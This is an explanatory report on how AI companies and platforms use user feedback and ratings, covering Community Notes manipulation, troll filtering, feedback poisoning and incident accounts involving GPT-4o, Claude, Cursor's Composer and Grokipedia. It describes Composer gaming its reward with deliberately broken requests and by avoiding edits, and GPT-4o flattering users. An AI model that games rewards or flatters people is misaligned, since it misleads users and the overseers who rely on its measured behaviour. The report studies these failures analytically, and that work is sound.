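A few accounts already have considerable influence. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's scoring code on its records up to December 2025 without the most active raters. Removing the top ten of about 1.3 million raters hid 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3 per cent. The most active raters were also the most polarised. These results do not show that the ten acted in bad faith. Some notes may have disappeared simply because they had fewer ratings left, which lowers a score under X's formula.

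Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the notes. During the 2024 British general election, five accounts worked together to remove corrections from 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservatives. They wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

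Notes on these posts lost their Helpful status more often than usual, and Indicator concludes that the group appears to have caused this. The evidence is only suggestive, because notes about elections tend to do badly anyway and other Conservatives may have voted against the same notes. The group sometimes failed, and some of its objections were correct. It is unclear who organised the group. Neither the Conservative Party nor X had answered Indicator's questions when the article appeared.

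Ordinary disagreement can have the same result. Hasan, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, describes a post from the same election that wrongly claimed the regulator Ofcom was investigating Channel 4 News. Some contributors wrote notes correcting the claim, others argued the post was not misleading, and no note appeared. A platform that punished everyone who voted against a correct note would punish many people who had simply misjudged it.

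Five accounts can matter because most notes have few raters. The median human-written note in De and colleagues' data had 23 raters, so five opponents would be more than a fifth of the total. Notes on a prime minister's posts probably attract more raters, so the same five accounts would have less influence on them.

Groups can also try to get a bad note displayed. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coordinated accounts could fake agreement between political opponents. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and they ran their tests offline on X's real data. Among recent notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7 per cent could have crossed the display threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes that already scored low enough to count as unhelpful could have done so.

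These figures apply to the core formula without X's other safeguards. They also assume that nobody else reacts, but a note that appears attracts new ratings, which may remove it.

### Telling helpful users from trolls

Manipulated training data can change a model's answers for all its users, not just mislead the readers of one post, as a manipulated note does. *LLM Hypnosis* found in laboratory tests that one ordinary user's feedback could plant false claims in small open models. The researchers did not test any company's live pipeline, so their result does not show whether a commercial chatbot would be equally vulnerable.

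Meta had to deal with hostile users when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 and invited people to rate its messages. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways of filtering out trolls in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. In their main test, a small model learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from about 20 simulated users. Half of the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time in the standard case.

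The filter divides the labelled messages into several parts. It trains a model on all but one part, uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. It can then discard individual labels that contradict the predictions. A stricter version also discards everything from users whose labels contradict the predictions too often.

| Users supplying the labels | Error with no filter | Error after dropping suspicious labels | Error after also dropping suspicious users | Error if all trolls' data were removed |
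|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half careless users | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Half trolls who call subtly unsafe messages safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering examples by a user's whole record helped considerably against standard trolls, because people who give one false label tend to give others. However, only 54 per cent of the examples that the stricter version of the filter removed in this case should have been removed. When everyone was honest, losing good labels raised the error slightly.

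In the last row, filtering made the model worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages. A company could face the same problem if only one group of users rated answers on an obscure subject.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tried removing suspicious users' ratings from a set of 94,428 real ratings of BlenderBot's messages. They trained a reward model to predict whether paid reviewers would call a message good. It was right 80.7 per cent of the time when trained on all the users' ratings and 82.0 per cent when trained without the suspicious users' ratings.

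The small gain may mean that carelessness and honest disagreement were bigger problems than malice. About 30 per cent of participants were abusive or tried to provoke the chatbot, but much of their feedback seemed sincere. When users in such conversations liked a message, reviewers agreed it was good 81 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent in ordinary conversations. Blocking everyone who insulted the chatbot would therefore have discarded many sound ratings.

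Complaints were less reliable than praise. The reviewers judged that 53 per cent of the messages users had called nonsensical were good, and 38 per cent of those called off-topic, compared with 82.5 per cent of messages with no feedback. A complaint was therefore a useful reason to look at a message, but weak grounds for training the model to avoid it.

### Reputation and the user who is right alone

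X's filter scores raters by how often they agree with the crowd's verdicts, and Meta's by how often they agree with a model trained on other users' labels. Both therefore penalise people who are right when most others are wrong. A pharmacist who repeatedly rejects a dose that other users accept would look like a troll. Discarding the pharmacist's corrections would remove the specialised knowledge that made user feedback attractive.

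One alternative is to test people on questions with known answers. Ju and colleagues did this with the paid workers who checked their data. They mixed a conversation they had already assessed into the workers' assignments and discarded all the work of anyone who judged it wrongly. Doing this with chatbot users would require experts to prepare the test questions and users to answer questions they had not asked. It could also miss a troll who behaves well on most subjects but lies about one.

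Reputation systems also need a record of each user's past behavior. Nudo and colleagues report that Community Notes raters must have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Stricter requirements would make fake accounts more expensive, but Selvam and colleagues warn that they would also exclude legitimate contributors. A chatbot company that ignored newcomers would miss corrections from people who complain only once, about the one subject they know well.

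### Asking people who did not choose the note

Agreement between independent users is harder to fake than a simple majority. X requires at least four favourable ratings from users on each side of the line it draws between opinions, as well as a high enough score. But true corrections can fail as a result, as DiResta found with the notes about the Los Angeles vote count. A correction from one knowledgeable user would not qualify for consideration.

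Agreement between the two sides also offers little protection if one organiser controls accounts on both. X therefore looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often. This works best against groups that attack many notes, because each joint vote adds evidence. Accounts that are active only for one election provide less evidence, and honest people with similar views may also vote alike.

Selvam and colleagues helped X add another check, which uses ratings from contributors whom X has asked to judge a note. If the score from these ratings differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not display the note. An attacker's accounts can pass this check only if X happens to ask enough of them. If X asks 1 per cent of contributors, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts as it would without the check. This estimate comes from modelling the attack rather than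 from a trial against real attackers.

The check can stop a group from promoting a bad note, but it does not restore a good note that a group has voted down, so it would not have protected the corrections on Sunak's posts. It also depends on enough people answering requests to rate notes they did not choose, when volunteers' attention is already scarce.

AI could make large groups of accounts much cheaper to run, though there is little public evidence on whether AI-run accounts already act as raters. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* measures how many notes AI helps to write, not who rates them. Selvam and colleagues note that no Community Notes product officially lets programs submit ratings, but that automation could cut the cost of each rating to almost nothing. AI agents may be able to submit ratings anyway, since they can now use ordinary websites. If so, checking who owns an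 account would matter more than checking how quickly it votes.

### Limiting any one account

A platform can also limit how much influence each account has. X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. If a note then scores too low, it must gather more ratings. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping individual activity or giving less weight to very active people. Either measure would slow the system down, because a fifth of raters supply about 80 per cent of the ratings.

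*Needs More Ratings* proposes a publication rule that caps the weight of each rating. The rule also withholds a note if one extra strongly unfavourable rating from either side would disqualify it. This safety margin removed 53 per cent of the notes that had passed the earlier tests. Without it, the rule would have published about four times as many additional notes, but raters judged those less helpful on average.

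In a test that combined this rule with X's existing system, one established account could suppress 5.6 per cent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 per cent under X's system alone. But five accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 per cent. The combined system displays a note if either set of rules approves it, so opponents have to block the note under both sets, while supporters need approval under only one.

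This trade-off would also affect a company collecting corrections to a chatbot. If the company investigates every complaint that passes at least one of several tests, it will miss fewer real faults, but organised groups will find it easier to create false alarms. The company can accept more false alarms when looking for faults than when choosing training data.

### Guarantees against the worst case

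Most defences are tested against particular attacks, so a new attack may defeat them. *Certified robustness* means a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) prove limits on the damage from an attacker who watches the model change and adapts. They assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the incoming data and can submit only values within a permitted range.

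One of their examples is a program that estimates an average. Each new piece of data moves the estimate a little towards the new value, and a penalty of strength σ pulls it back towards zero. In the long run, the estimate settles on average at

average of the incoming data / (1 + σ).

Suppose the true average is 10, and an attacker supplies 5 per cent of the data, always submitting the highest permitted value, 100. With no penalty, the estimate settles around 14.5. With a penalty of σ = 0.25, it settles around 11.6. But the same penalty makes the estimate less accurate when nobody attacks, giving 8 instead of 10.

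Bose and colleagues choose the strength of such defences to minimise the error expected without an attack plus a multiple of the guaranteed worst-case error. A larger multiple gives more protection but worse performance when there is no attack. They derived guarantees only for estimating averages and for simple classifiers that separate two groups with a straight boundary. Chatbots are far more complicated, and a company would also have to know roughly what share of its feedback was hostile.

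### Human review before training

Paying people to review messages helped BlenderBot much more than filtering out suspicious users. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 22,928 ratings by paid reviewers. Although this model had about a quarter as much data as the one trained on filtered user ratings, it was right 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent. Combining the two sources raised accuracy to 89.2 per cent. The comparison favours the paid ratings, because paid reviewers also supplied the answers for the test.

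The researchers also compared ways of training a smaller version of the chatbot. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings raised the share of replies scored as good from 83.3 to 85.1 per cent. When a reward model learned from users' ratings and then labelled all the chatbot's messages, the share rose to 89.5 per cent. A reward model that had also learned from paid reviewers and safety data raised it to 90.4 per cent. That last reward model also scored the replies, so its result may be too high.

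Review takes a lot of labor. In the BlenderBot study, three people assessed each message. Reviewers can also be wrong, as Wen and colleagues' paid evaluators often were. Ordinary reviewers might reject the pharmacist's correction for the same reason other users accepted the dose.

Companies can reduce the cost by reviewing only some of the feedback, such as ratings that contradict the majority, which include both trolls' ratings and corrections from lone users who are right. If a filter sends these ratings to a specialist instead of deleting them automatically, the valid corrections aren't lost. The specialist can check the dose against a medical reference, which counting more votes would not do.

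## Incident reports: what happened when companies relied on user feedback

Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of its own testers thought the model seemed off. The company released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. Accounts of such failures show how user feedback works in products with millions of users, a setting that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. Companies write most of these accounts, but journalists and users have investigated some of the same events.

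### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tunes ChatGPT with several rewards, which score qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and included newer data.

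The update did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

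The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was less happy. It thought the update, which staff called HH, prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but the company had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on its good figures rather than a few people's impressions.

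OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained in public that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

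Ratings and repeat visits had favoured the faulty model, but public complaints helped expose it. Both kinds of feedback may have been accurate, since most people in the A/B test could well have enjoyed the praise while a vocal minority found it absurd. A thumbs-up also records a reaction to a single reply, and someone told once that their business plan is brilliant may simply be pleased. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In public, people could compare replies and discover that ChatGPT was praising everyone's plans, and they described the fault in their complaints.

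It is less certain how much the thumbs reward contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its own account, OpenAI is more cautious. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Williams and colleagues' simulations make this plausible, but OpenAI's account does not compare the model trained with and without the thumbs reward.

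The version that OpenAI restored also flattered people. The company went back only to an update from late March, because an older version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The reward based on thumbs data that OpenAI added in April cannot explain flattery in March, unless the company was already training on that data in other ways, as its first statement suggests.

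In March, Altman and other company leaders had also begun to receive emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were early signs of the fault, but they were phrased as praise. Altman asked staff to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

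Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though this doesn't establish that flattery caused them. In August, OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default model. The company had acted within a weekend on the flattery that people mocked in public, but it took about four months to replace the milder version.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

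Many users did not want the replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after a flood of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model, while others preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. ("Others" may be too neat, since many probably wanted both.)

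OpenAI says their requests also shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Commercial pressure pushed the company in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

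OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them were so attached to the model that they built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

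It is reasonable for users to want a warmer chatbot, and letting them choose a tone is a sensible response. But when users ask for GPT-4o's warmth, they may also be asking for a model that agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in thumbs ratings, which were higher for conversations that put people's judgment at risk. In April, OpenAI moved away from sycophancy in response to complaints, but in August further complaints led it back towards a model known for being sycophantic. It acted within days both times, so the speed of its response is weak evidence of whether the feedback had identified a fault.

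### Claude: real faults that looked like noise

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of why users were complaining about Claude. Both times, users had noticed a real decline that the company's tests had missed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026 and mainly concerns Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software.

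| What went wrong | What users could see | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| A server setting corrupted the output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Inconsistent answers | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 |
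| Claude Code reasoned less by default | It seemed less intelligent | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| New instructions limited the length of messages | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from the normal variation in complaints, as expected when reports are unsorted. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the error much more frequent. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

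Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change that had seemed routine. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed no decline. Sorting the complaints by server would have helped, but users couldn't tell which server had answered them, so they could report only that Claude had got worse.

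Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down in Claude sends Anthropic the whole conversation, so it provides evidence that a complaint on social media does not. Anthropic could find bugs faster by loosening the rules, but its engineers would have to read more of users' private conversations.

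User reports helped find one of the faults. Anthropic first saw the dropped-word bug in its small model Haiku 3.5, and undid the change that caused it there on 4 September. It then noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, matched the bug, and undid the change there on 12 September.

It would be natural to conclude from the table that visible errors get faster fixes, since the stray Thai characters lasted only eight days. But the routing error was also harder to notice at first because it affected so few requests. Anthropic deployed a fix six days after the error spread widely, which is about as fast. (The fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service, and longer on Amazon's.)

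### When fixing one complaint causes another

The first of the 2026 problems began when users complained to Anthropic that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In response, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium on 4 March. In its own tests, this made results slightly worse and waits much shorter.

Users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. This was weak evidence that they approved, because few people change a default, even one that makes the product worse for them. From behaviour alone, Anthropic might have concluded that they were content, but customers' explicit complaints persuaded it to restore the higher setting on 7 April.

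The second problem was a bug in a feature that Anthropic introduced on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each change to a program. The feature was meant to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the bug made Claude Code keep deleting it at every turn. Human and automated code reviewers missed the bug, as did staff who used the product, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

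Anthropic describes a conversation left idle for an hour as a corner case, but it was ordinary for the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such conversations open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. This is one person's experience, but user reports like it are valuable because engineers can know how a feature works without knowing how people might use it.

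The third problem involved new instructions for Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks, and the first set of tests showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, so the company removed the instructions on 20 April.

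These overlapping changes affected different people at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff could reproduce what users described. It says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

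### What detailed reports added

One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before acting to editing the code straight away. This symptom closely matches the causes Anthropic later identified.

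The analysis also had weaknesses. According to a note in the version posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Claude produced it from the user's data and had deleted most of the logs from January, the last good month, leaving only a summary. The missing logs make the before-and-after comparison less reliable.

The analysis linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, disputed this on Hacker News (as bcherny), saying the change affected only what appeared on the screen, not how much Claude reasoned. If so, the user had measured a real decline but picked the wrong cause. But the note dates the start of the decline to February, and the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem came on 4 March. Either something else went wrong in February or the early signs were due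 to chance.

In a later exchange, some users gave Cherny the reference numbers of their feedback reports, and he read all five transcripts. The settings were correct, so the lower default was not to blame. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as the version number of a payment company's software, while its answers were right in the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, and told users how to switch it off while the company investigated. Five transcripts were too few to establish how common the problem was, but they gave engineers a specific cause to test.

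OpenAI's search for the source of an odd habit was easier because the company could look for a specific word. Its models had begun putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that both the company and some users noticed a further rise after GPT-5.4, which led to the first clue.

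An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward used to train this personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training of the next model, GPT-5.5, had started before anyone found the cause, and the mentions of goblins returned, so correcting a deployed model may not keep the same fault out of the next one.

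### Cursor's five-hour training loop

OpenAI and Anthropic used complaints to decide what to repair. Cursor goes further and continually retrains Composer, the model in its code editor, on how users react. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. The editor records users' reactions to the current version, and Cursor's software converts them into rewards and uses those to adjust the model's weights. The company releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

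Cursor works this quickly because the model learns best from users' reactions to its recent behaviour. If the reactions are to an older version, training is harder and may reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it is useful. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each round needs billions of tokens from user interactions.

Cursor tested Composer 1.5 on users who let the editor choose their model. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not give the original rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the change in dissatisfied messages is relative, a starting rate of 10 per cent would have fallen to about 9.7 per cent.

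That would still be worthwhile for a widely used product. People can also judge code better than business advice, since bad code often fails. But Cursor trains on users' responses, so the first two measures probably overlap with what the training rewarded. They show that the training changed users' reactions in the intended direction. A user may also keep an edit because they missed the bug in it, and faster responses alone might improve people's mood.

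Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without writing better code. It has to send a correctly formed request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because these attempts never counted against it. Training presumably made ordinary failed attempts less likely but didn't discourage broken requests, so broken requests became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

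Composer also learned a subtler trick, which was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so no single question would have looked suspicious. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

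### Does every reward hack become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done will complain. They see each attempted hack as a bug report that helps the company improve its training.

Neither example quite supports this. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the account mentions no user complaints about them. It doesn't explain how the company discovered the broken requests. Staff could recognise the decline in editing because they were tracking something other than the reward and had some idea of how often a useful coding assistant should edit, and without that measure there might have been no report.

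The argument also depends heavily on the reward capturing what users want. GPT-4o's flattery raised user approval, so a company that trusted its ratings would have seen an improvement rather than a bug. Cursor is most likely to catch hacks that annoy people or shift a metric it already tracks. It is less likely to catch code that looks tidy and runs on the first try but fails a month later. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that training can encourage such code.

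Updating a model quickly can also make faults harder to trace. OpenAI monitored the completed GPT-4o release for two days before deciding that the model was at fault. At its fastest pace, Cursor could have replaced Composer nine times in those two days. If complaints take that long to build up, staff may struggle to work out which version caused them, much as Anthropic struggled with overlapping changes. Cursor's tests before each release reduce this risk, but only for faults the tests can detect.

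Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to become rarer as coding agents work longer on their own. Users now react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but they may respond to an agent working in the background only every few hours or less often. The researchers believe this feedback will be clearer because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

Clearer feedback on the result may reveal less about the steps that led to it. Rejecting a single edit identifies the mistake, but a user who rejects six hours of work may not know which of several hundred actions caused the problem. The rejection would also arrive after Cursor had replaced the model, so the company would have to train on reactions to an older version or update the model less often. An unsupervised agent can also build on an early mistake for hours. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that drops in quality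 are obvious in interactive use but stay hidden in automated work until several tasks later.

### Grokipedia and the AI that judges corrections

xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025. Its model, Grok, writes the articles and approves or rejects the changes that readers suggest through a form. Many of these suggestions and decisions are public, so researchers have been able to study them.

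For *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), Hadad, Loru and colleagues collected 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 people made to Grokipedia in the first month. On Wikipedia, the pages that drew the largest share of editors were mostly about people in the news. Grokipedia's contributors concentrated on Musk and his companies, prominent political figures and long-running controversies such as climate change. Their suggestions therefore covered a narrow and probably unrepresentative part of the encyclopedia, although the feature was new at the time.

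CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70 per cent of human suggestions and two thirds of its own, which by then made up more than three quarters of all suggestions. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) later examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. In the first few months, Grokipedia decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes, much faster than any human system in this field. It approved 76.5 per cent of factual edits.

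A fast decision can still be wrong. None of these studies checked whether the accepted edits were accurate, so the approval rates may reflect good suggestions or an easily persuaded model. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes a mistaken entry and how contributors can request a correction. An experienced Wikipedia editor told Savage that nobody edits Grokipedia by hand, and that the only way to change an entry is to cite sources and try to convince the AI. The AI that reviews corrections also wrote the entries, so it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error. In January 2026, a day after the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him.

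Grok then stopped accepting or rejecting users' suggestions. DiResta and Robertson found no decisions after about 24 April 2026. To check whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted an uncontroversial update saying that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Other users had already suggested the same update, some the day after the sale on 12 June, and all of those suggestions were still pending. By August, 13,002 suggestions were in the queue, and people were still adding about 216 a week.

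The halt lasted about five months. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had resumed processing users' suggestions. A day later, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described a new version of the site with a redesigned page for following edits.

A few very committed contributors lost the most during the halt. Thirteen of them had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, or 42.6 per cent of all human suggestions. They had no one to ask on Grokipedia, whereas on Wikipedia they could have changed the articles themselves or argued with another editor. One contributor reported that an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end.

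The public log was also unreliable. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten many of its articles on 14 March, after which the log listed some accepted edits as rejected because the site could no longer find the passages they referred to. In one entry, nine of ten approved edits now appeared as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article. Grokipedia's records can show how an AI reviewer handled corrections, how quickly it did so and when it stopped, but they cannot yet show whether the reviewer made the encyclopedia more accurate.

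### What companies leave out

Companies decide which incidents to explain, and they have little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing. The complaints about GPT-4o and Claude turned out to be justified, but nobody outside these companies knows how many similar increases in complaints were false alarms. The cases show that users can detect faults that professional tests miss, but not how often a rise in complaints means that something is wrong.

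Even a detailed postmortem leaves things out. The three causes in Anthropic's April account do not include Cherny's suspicion that Claude sometimes skipped its reasoning. A Reddit user cited by InfoQ claimed that the limits on message length were still in place after Anthropic announced their removal. OpenAI described the version of GPT-4o it restored as more balanced, but reporters established that this version was sycophantic too. Cursor, which sells the model it was writing about, could describe only the reward hacks it had caught.

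Incident reports leave out faults that no user noticed, because those faults never led to an incident. A company can look for some of them by reading a random sample of conversations. OpenAI's safety team did this after GPT-5's release and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). That would be about 560,000 people. Someone in that state is unlikely to report the chatbot for agreeing with them.
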